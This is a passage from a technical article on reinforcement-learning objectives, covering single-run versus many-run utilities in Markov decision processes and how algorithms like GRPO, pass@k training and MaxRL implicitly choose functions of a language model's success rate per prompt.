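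To find these policies, Mutti and colleagues turn the single-run problem into ordinary reinforcement learning. They make the whole history part of the state and give a reward of f(d) at the end of the run, where d is the share of steps spent in each state. A single reward can then express the objective, but three states and 20 steps give about 3.5 billion possible sequences of states. For entropy, the order of visits doesn't matter, so the agent only needs its current state and a count of visits to each state. There are only 231 ways to divide 20 visits among three states, although this number also grows quickly with the number of states.

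They also bound the loss from optimising the average when only n runs will take place. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most

4LT · √(2S · ln(4T/δ) / n)

where S is the number of states, T is the length of a run, and L limits how fast f can change with the visit shares. The bound shrinks as 1/√n but is very loose for small n. With three states, six steps, L = 1 and 95% confidence, it is about 146 for a single run, although entropy over three states can't exceed 1.1. Strictly speaking, no finite L exists for entropy, because its slope is infinite at zero. The case for taking the gap seriously therefore rests more on the examples than on this bound.

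### Whether longer runs close the gap

Mutti and colleagues suggest that the difference between one run and many fades when runs are infinitely long. *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2024) shows that this is true only in some cases. One of its counterexamples has the same structure as the locked rooms. From the starting state, the agent enters one of two states and can never leave it, so even an infinitely long run visits only one of the two.

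If f measures long-run frequencies, the gap disappears when the environment has no such traps, meaning that every deterministic stationary policy leads to a single group of states that the agent keeps revisiting, regardless of chance events. Each run then has the same long-run frequencies as the average over runs. If a policy can lead to two or more such groups, the gap can remain.

With discounting, the gap generally remains even without traps, because the early steps carry most of the weight and even an infinite run is effectively a short sample. For γ = 0.9, the first ten steps carry 65% of the total weight.

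Santos and colleagues prove a lower bound on the gap for functions with enough curvature, including entropy. Over n runs, it is at least

(c / 2n) · (sum of the variances of the visit shares in a single run)

where c measures the curvature of f. For the coin toss between two locked rooms, c is 1 and each room's share is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so it has a variance of 1/4. The gap must therefore be at least 1/(4n). The table above gives 0.053 for ten runs and 0.005 for a hundred, about twice the bound in each case. Santos and colleagues also give an upper bound for discounted problems that shrinks as 1/√n. Making the runs longer removes the error from cutting them off early, but doesn't compensate for having too few of them.

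Santos and colleagues compared the two objectives for fixed policies in three small environments. With discounting, the scores differed substantially when there were few runs. As the discount factor approached 1, the difference disappeared in two environments but remained in the one with two traps. They then added a little noise, so that the agent could move from any state to any other by chance. This removed the remaining difference for long-run frequencies, but not for discounted ones.

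The result for long-run frequencies may have little practical use if escape is rare. If a locked door opens by itself once in a thousand steps, the agent spends equal time in each room over an infinite run, but will usually visit only one room in a run of a hundred steps.

For a discounted problem with a single run, *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) proposes planning during the run. The algorithm uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible continuations from the current situation and concentrates on the promising ones, so the agent doesn't need to prepare a decision for every possible history in advance. In the paper's experiments, the algorithm performed better than the methods it was compared with.

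### When to judge the average

The average over many runs is the right measure when the results are pooled and only the total matters, as in exploration to collect training data. If a robot makes 100 runs in the building with two locked rooms, the coin toss produces about 50 runs in each room, and it doesn't matter to whoever uses the data that no single run covered both. Mutti and colleagues' main examples, such as a trading strategy or a self-driving car, are more like the patient who is treated only once.

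If the number of runs is small but greater than one, the designer can optimise for that number directly. Two robots that each toss a coin to choose between two rooms enter the same room half the time and score 0.347 on average. If the designer sends one to each room, they score ln 2 (about 0.693) every time. *Enhancing Diversity in Parallel Agents* (2025) studies this kind of problem, with several agents exploring at once and the objective based on the entropy of their combined visits.

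For linear objectives, the number of runs makes no difference. Mutti and colleagues say the same of problems with a linear cap on costs. This is right if the cap applies to the average cost across runs, but a cap on each run calls for a different policy, as in the two-action example.

Even when the average over many runs is the right thing to measure, entropy may be the wrong function of it. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) describes an agent that doesn't know which of two possible worlds it is in. One action leads to a final state that reveals the answer. The other leads to one of the two final states at random. With γ = 0.9, the random action has an entropy of 0.949 and the revealing action has an entropy of 0.325, so every policy that maximises entropy avoids the revealing action. The runs of such a policy look the same in both worlds, so collecting more of them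 would not show which world the agent is in.

Another objective is the number of distinct states visited within a run. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) penalises language-model agents for repeating observations. For runs of a fixed length, this maximises the number of different observations in each run, but it need not maximise entropy across runs. An agent that takes the same varied route every time would score well, even though its pooled runs would contain only the same few observations.

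## Training language models on answers marked right or wrong

Developers often train language models on questions whose answers a program can check, for example by comparing a final number with an answer key or by running tests on code. The model answers each question several times, the program marks each answer right or wrong, and training makes the right answers more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

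A prompt is a question put to the model. Each answer is one run, with a return of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the expected return on a prompt is p, the chance that the model answers it correctly. The model has a separate expected return for each prompt.

### One objective behind several algorithms

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several common training algorithms maximise the average over prompts of h(p), where h is an increasing function that depends on the algorithm. The function applies outside the average over answers but inside the average over prompts. The algorithms share four steps:

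1. Pick a prompt.
2. Sample M answers from the current model.
3. Give each answer a weight based on the marks.
4. Change the model to make answers with positive weights more likely and answers with negative weights less likely.

Designers usually justify their choice of weights as a way to make the updates less noisy. Davis and Recht show that the weights also determine h:

| Algorithm | Weight of an answer | h(p) |
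|---|---|---|
| Plain REINFORCE | 1 if right, 0 if wrong | p |
| Rejection sampling | 1 divided by the share of right answers if right, 0 if wrong | close to ln p |
| GRPO | mark minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation | close to 2 arcsin √p |

REINFORCE (1992) maximises the plain average of p, the probability that the model answers a question correctly. Rejection sampling trains only on the right answers, and dividing by their share gives the objective a slope of about 1/p, the slope of ln p. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) appeared in 2024 with the DeepSeekMath models and became a standard method for training models to reason.

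### Where GRPO's arcsine comes from

If the model gives very many answers to a prompt, the average mark is p and the standard deviation of the marks is √(p(1 − p)). An answer with mark r then has the weight (r − p)/√(p(1 − p)). Write π for the probability that the model gives a particular answer. The expected update is

E[(r − p) · ∇ln π] / √(p(1 − p))

The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so ∇ln π averages to zero and subtracting p makes no difference to the expectation. What remains in the numerator is E[r · ∇ln π], which is the ordinary policy gradient ∇p. The expected update is therefore

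∇p / √(p(1 − p))

The gradient of h(p) is h′(p) · ∇p. GRPO multiplies ∇p by h′(p) = 1/√(p(1 − p)), so it maximizes h(p) = 2 arcsin √p.

Without the division, the slope would be 1 and GRPO would maximise the plain average. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division for this reason. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) identifies the division as the only step that changes the objective, since subtracting the group's average only rescales the expected update by a constant. Dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation would make the objective close to the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)).

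*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) points out that the arcsine is a variance-stabilising transform in statistics. An estimate of p from n answers has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, which is largest when p is one half. On the scale of 2 arcsin √p, the variance is about 1/n for most values of p, so equal distances are about equally easy to detect. This makes the scale useful for measuring progress, but equal distances on it are not necessarily equally valuable.

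### What a finite group of answers changes

In practice, a group often has only 8 or 16 answers. Davis and Recht give the exact slope for any group size M. Suppose s of the other M − 1 answers are right. Let b(s) be the weight that an answer gets if it is right, and a(s) the weight it gets if it is wrong. Then

h′(p) = Σ [b(s) − a(s)] · P(s of the other M − 1 answers are right)

With two answers per prompt, GRPO gives weights of 1 and −1 if the marks differ and 0 if they agree. Whether the other answer is right or wrong, the difference b − a is 1, so the slope is 1 for every p. With three answers the slope is also constant, at √2. GRPO with groups of two or three therefore maximises the plain average, despite the division. (This ignores the small constant that GRPO adds to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.)

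When a group has four or more answers, prompts with p near 0 or 1 get more weight than those with p near 0.5, but the difference is smaller than the arcsine objective implies. In a group of eight, a prompt with p = 0.05 gets 1.33 times the weight of one with p = 0.5, compared with 2.29 times under the arcsine objective.

The shortfall arises because a group of answers that all get the same mark produces no update. The chance of such a "silent" group is pᴹ + (1 − p)ᴹ, or 66% for p = 0.05 and eight answers. Bay and Yearick calculate that coming close to the arcsine takes about 10 answers when p is 0.5, but about 70 when p is 0.05. On Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates, they find that 44% of groups of eight would be silent. Another variant, DAPO, discards silent groups and samples more prompts to replace them. This makes training more efficient but doesn't by itself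 change h, because the discarded groups contributed nothing.

On Big-Math, the division still increases very hard and very easy prompts' share of the gradient from 13.9% to 24.7%. Bay and Yearick also simulated training on 6,000 prompts, each represented only by an adjustable chance of success. GRPO made progress on the hardest prompts, while Dr. GRPO stalled. The simulation leaves out how an update for one prompt changes a real language model's answers to others.

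### Two models and two prompts

Suppose model A answers the first of two prompts correctly 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time. For model B the figures are 50% and 45%. The table also includes pass@2, the chance that at least one of two independent answers is right:

| Average over the two prompts | Model A | Model B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.5 | 0.475 | A |
| arcsin √p | 0.785 | 0.760 | A |
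| ln p | −1.20 | −0.75 | B |
| pass@2 | 0.59 | 0.724 | B |

A reward with fixed prompt weights can rank B above A, but only if the second prompt has more than 53% of the weight. A third model, C, reverses A's strengths, with chances of 10% and 90%. Under the logarithm and pass@2, C has the same score as A, so it also ranks below B. For a fixed weighting to rank B above C, the first prompt must have more than 52% of the weight. No weighting can meet both conditions, and by the theorem on linear weightings, no other Markov reward can rank B above both A and C.

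### When h changes the best model

With only one prompt, h is an increasing function of a single expected return, so it affects how training proceeds but not which policy is optimal. *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the same result for GRPO with a single prompt, where the expected update is the plain gradient multiplied by a factor that depends on p.

With several prompts, the choice of h changes the full ranking of models, but not necessarily which model is best. Davis and Recht point out that if a model can answer every prompt perfectly, p = 1 on every prompt is optimal for every increasing h. They compare this to classification, where different loss functions lead to the same boundary if a straight line can separate the classes perfectly.

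If a perfect model is out of reach, h can change which model is best. Suppose a model can't distinguish two kinds of prompt. The right answer is "yes" for 70% of prompts and "no" for the other 30%. If the model answers "yes" with probability q, its chance of success is q on the first kind and 1 − q on the second. The best q depends on the objective:

| Objective | Best q | Right at the first attempt | Right at least once in two attempts |
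|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1 | 70% | 70% |
| GRPO, any group size | 1 | 70% | 70% |
| Logarithm | 0.7 | 58% | 79% |
| Pass@2 | 0.7 | 58% | 79% |
| Pass@4 | 0.57 | 53% | 77% |

GRPO leads to the same result as the plain average because its function has the same slope at q and 1 − q. A small increase in q therefore always gains more on the 70% than it loses on the 30%. The logarithm makes the model's answers match the true frequencies, which is why it is also popular for training classifiers. But a user who accepts the first answer would be better off with a model that always says "yes".

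### Pass@k as an expectation over several answers

In general, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k independent answers is right:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For k above 1, this is a curved function of p, so it counts as an outer nonlinear objective if each answer is a run. But if all k answers together form one run, it is an ordinary expected return, with a reward of 1 if any answer is right and 0 otherwise. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, describe their method in the second way, as maximising the expected best reward in a set of answers instead of the average reward.

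Any polynomial in an expected return can be read similarly. If G₁, …, Gⱼ are the returns of j independent runs of the same policy, the expectation of their product is the product of their expectations:

E[G₁ · G₂ · … · Gⱼ] = Jʲ

Every term of a polynomial is therefore an expectation over independent runs, and a polynomial of degree k needs k runs. This holds for any reward, including those that aren't just 0 or 1. The squared distance from a target, for example, is

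(J − a)² = E[(G₁ − a)(G₂ − a)]

Suppose a policy returns 10 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, and the target is 4. In two independent runs, both return 10 with probability 0.16, and the product of their deviations from the target is 36. Only one returns 10 with probability 0.48, which gives a product of −24, and neither does with probability 0.36, which gives 16. The average product is 5.76 − 11.52 + 5.76 = 0, which is correct because the policy's expected return equals the target. Squaring the deviation of a single run would instead give an average of 24, because it adds the variance of the return.

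A designer can thus state a polynomial objective with a single reward by defining a run as k copies of the original run. But the agent must use the same policy in every copy and must not remember the other copies. If the model in the yes-or-no example could remember its first answer, it could say "yes" and then "no" and always be right within two attempts, instead of at most 79% of the time. Similarly, an agent with memory and a target return of 4 could deliberately get 10 in one copy and 0 in the other. Its score would be −(10 − 4)(0 − 4) = 24, although the intended objective, −(J − a)², can never be positive.

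The definition of a run also determines whether pass@2 satisfies the independence axiom. Suppose a company chooses between models A and C by tossing a coin. If it tosses once for each pair of answers, pass@2 is 0.59, the same as for either model alone, as expected of an ordinary average. If it tosses again for every answer, each answer's chance of success is one half on both prompts, and pass@2 rises to 0.75. The mixture then ranks above both models, which violates the axiom.

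### Training on pass@k

Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2026), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, compare several methods of training on pass@k. The slope of pass@k is

k · (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹

where the second factor is the chance that k − 1 other answers are all wrong. A right answer only helps if the others would have failed, so the model gets little credit for a prompt it already answers well.

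An algorithm can estimate this factor from a larger group. Suppose five of eight answers to a prompt are wrong, and let k be 3. For each right answer, five of the seven others are wrong. Two drawn at random from those seven are both wrong with probability 10/21, so the right answer gets a weight of 3 · 10/21, or about 1.43. The average update over groups is exactly the gradient of pass@3. Davis and Recht show that suitable weights make the average update equal the gradient for any polynomial whose degree is at most the group size, so these objectives avoid the bias that estimated slopes generally have.

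Another method, which Thrampoulidis and colleagues attribute to Chen and others (2025), marks sets of k answers and divides by the standard deviation of those marks, as GRPO does. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that with many answers per prompt, the method maximises (2/k) · arcsin √(pass@k). This ranks models exactly as pass@k does for a single prompt, but for several prompts the division again changes the trade-off between them.

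### MaxRL and the logarithm

Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues develop the logarithmic objective further in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and call their method MaxRL. It builds on a standard series for the logarithm:

ln p = −Σ (1 − p)ᵏ / k = −(1 − p) − (1 − p)²/2 − (1 − p)³/3 − …

Each power (1 − p)ᵏ is the chance that k independent answers are all wrong. The first term alone is p − 1, which gives the same ranking of models as p. Tajwar and colleagues therefore describe standard reinforcement learning as a first-order approximation to the logarithm. MaxRL keeps the first T terms.

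The series also expresses ln p as an expectation over independent answers, though with no limit on their number. Suppose the model keeps answering a prompt until it is right, and receives a penalty of 1 for its first wrong answer, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on. It receives the k-th penalty with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so its expected total penalty is −ln p. If the series has only T terms, the penalties stop after T wrong answers.

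The basic algorithm samples N answers, averages ∇ln π over the right ones and skips the prompt if there are none. When at least one answer is right, the expected update is ∇p/p, the gradient of ln p. This happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, so the slope is

[1 − (1 − p)ᴺ] / p = 1 + (1 − p) + … + (1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹

which is the slope of the first N terms. Sampling more answers therefore changes the objective itself, whereas in plain REINFORCE it only reduces noise. This estimator is the same as Davis and Recht's version of rejection sampling with a fixed number of answers, and their exact formula for h equals MaxRL's first N terms plus a constant. Tajwar and colleagues also subtract the group's average mark to reduce noise, which leaves N − 1 terms. In code, the change from GRPO is to divide by the group's average mark instead of its standard deviation.

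The slopes show how much each objective values a small gain in p:

| Chance p | Plain average | Arcsine | Logarithm | MaxRL, 16 terms | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10.1 | 100 | 14.9 | 13.8 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.3 | 10 | 8.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 | below 0.001 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 10.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | below 0.001 |

MaxRL and pass@16 give similar weight to the hardest prompts, but pass@16 gives almost no weight to a prompt that the model answers correctly half the time.

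### The MaxRL experiments

The first experiment used image classification, where ordinary supervised training can maximise the logarithm exactly. Tajwar and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 network from scratch on ImageNet photographs, with a reward of 1 for sampling the correct label. The untrained network chose the correct label about 0.1% of the time, and REINFORCE made almost no progress from there. MaxRL approached the results of supervised training when it sampled 1,024 or more labels per image. GRPO also improved with more samples but performed worse.

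The second trained a small model, with about 3 million parameters, to find paths through mazes. After 9,000 training steps, MaxRL with 4 answers per maze did better than RLOO, a less noisy form of REINFORCE, with 128. MaxRL with 16 did better than GRPO with 128.

For a wider comparison, they trained the maze model for 20,000 steps and a language model with 360 million parameters, SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, for 50 passes through GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All methods in the table sampled 128 answers per prompt, and the scores are percentages:

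| Method | Mazes, pass@1 | Mazes, pass@256 | GSM8K, pass@1 | GSM8K, pass@16 | GSM8K, pass@1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | – | – | 27.5 | 38.8 | 48.5 |
| GRPO | 39.6 | 43.0 | 29.3 | 40.1 | 48.8 |
| GRPO with an entropy bonus | 47.2 | 54.0 | 31.1 | 42.4 | 51.6 |
| Walder and Karkhanis's method, k = 16 | 74.5 | 77.9 | 30.7 | 53.6 | 75.9 |
| MaxRL | 84.4 | 94.3 | 33.2 | 60.3 | 83.4 |

On GSM8K, RLOO and GRPO reached their best pass@1 after about 10 passes over the training data, and MaxRL overtook them after about 30. MaxRL also scored higher on pass@16 (60.3%) than the method that trains directly on pass@16 (53.6%). Tajwar and colleagues suggest that MaxRL uses the data better because it combines many values of k, but they leave the explanation to future work.

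The largest runs trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on about 50,000 mathematics problems for 1,000 steps, with 16 answers per problem. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on four sets of test problems. In seven of the eight combinations of model and test, it had a higher pass@k than both GRPO and the original model. With a perfect checker to pick out right answers, MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer attempts than GRPO. Trained with MaxRL, the larger model solved 27 of the 30 problems in the AIME 2025 mathematics competition at least once in 4,096 attempts, while the original model and the GRPO version each solved 23.

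A checker isn't always available, so Tajwar and colleagues also scored the larger model on its most frequent answer. MaxRL scored higher than GRPO on all five tests, but sometimes only slightly. On AIME 2025, MaxRL scored 26.7% and GRPO 23.3%, a difference of one problem.

They also tested √p as an alternative h. Its slope rises for hard prompts, as GRPO's does, but doesn't rise again for easy ones. MaxRL matched or beat √p on all four main mathematics tests, so its advantage over GRPO doesn't come only from how GRPO treats easy prompts. All methods used the same settings in these comparisons, including the learning rate. MaxRL produces larger gradients, so tuning each method separately might change the size of the gaps between them.

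The finding that GRPO does worse than the original model at high k also depends on how large a k is tested. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that GRPO raised Qwen3-1.7B-Base from 19.2% to 42.6% at pass@1 and from 62.7% to 69.4% at pass@32, across five tests and one training run. GRPO stayed ahead throughout, but its lead shrank from 23 points to 7. The two results are compatible if the original model catches up only after many more than 32 attempts.

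### Is there a reason to prefer the logarithm?

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any h over the identity, h(p) = p. They are unsure why the arcsine would be a good choice, and they doubt that the logarithm has a rigorous justification in this setting. They compare arguing over GRPO and REINFORCE to arguing over two standard loss functions in classification, where the better choice varies by task.

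Tajwar and colleagues consider the logarithm the principled objective. In supervised learning, researchers usually maximise the log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct labels. In their view, people train on expected reward only because they can't differentiate through the sampling of answers, and MaxRL removes much of that obstacle.

Davis and Recht had already raised a difficulty with this argument. The usual interpretation as maximum likelihood requires a single correct answer. Mathematics problems often meet this condition if, as in Tajwar and colleagues' work, only the final answer counts and the reasoning is treated as a hidden intermediate step. But some of their mazes have several valid paths, so the only "label" there is that the path is correct.

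The sum of ln p over all prompts is the logarithm of the probability that a model gets every prompt right with one attempt at each, so it ranks models by that probability. Model A gets both prompts right with probability 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.09 and model B with probability 0.5 · 0.45 = 0.225, so B ranks higher. This ranking is sensible if the prompts are steps in a single calculation and one mistake spoils the result. For unrelated questions, the plain average is more natural because it measures the expected share of right answers.

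The better argument for the logarithm is that it may be a good training objective even for a designer who only cares about the plain average. A prompt with p = 0.01 offers little immediate gain, but learning to answer it may help later. In the experiments, MaxRL achieved a higher pass@1 than RLOO, which maximises pass@1 directly. This is compatible with Davis and Recht's position, because they accept that h can affect training and that the best choice of h depends on the context. However, the yes-or-no example shows that a model that fully optimises the logarithm can have a lower pass@1 than one that fully optimises the average.

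*RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) studies a family of objectives that runs from the plain average through something like the logarithm to functions that favour hard prompts even more. Zheng finds that the best objective depends on how the model will be evaluated, how strongly the evaluation measure responds to changes in p, and how noisy the updates are. It isn't necessarily the one closest to the logarithm.

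### A trade-off inside a normalisation step

A developer who divides by the standard deviation to stabilise training also sets how much progress on a hard prompt counts relative to an easy one. Under the arcsine, a small increase in p counts five times as much at 0.99 as at 0.5. Few people would choose this weighting if asked directly. Tajwar and colleagues conjecture that the extra weight on easy prompts contributes to GRPO's loss of variety, but they haven't tested this.

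One remedy is to multiply GRPO's update by the share of wrong answers. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that this amounts to maximising

arcsin √p + √(p(1 − p))

They interpret the second term as a regulariser that encourages the model to leave some probability on wrong answers and so keep exploring. The slope is now √((1 − p)/p), which falls to zero as p approaches 1 but never becomes negative, so p = 1 remains the best result for any single prompt. In the yes-or-no example, this change lowers the best q from 1 to 0.7, the same value as under the logarithm.

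The choice of prompts has a similar effect. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) proves that every rule for sampling prompts according to their success rate corresponds to an objective. If a developer trains with GRPO in large groups and samples each prompt in proportion to √(p(1 − p)), the sampling cancels GRPO's division by the same quantity, and the objective is the plain average again. Comparing two algorithms therefore requires looking at how each selects prompts as well as its formula for the weights.

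These weights depend on the model's current success rate, not on the prompt's importance. If a training set mixes mathematics problems with tests of whether the model refuses dangerous requests, the balance between them shifts as the model improves at one or the other. A developer who cares more about one kind of prompt can give it a larger fixed weight, but h will still raise or lower its overall weight during training.

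Marking errors can also distort how prompts are weighted. Mroueh (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examines how noisy feedback can hurt learning with GRPO. If the answer key is wrong, a capable model will rarely give the answer the checker accepts, so the prompt looks very hard. The logarithm then gives that prompt one of the largest weights in the training set, and whenever the model happens to produce the accepted wrong answer, training makes that answer more likely.
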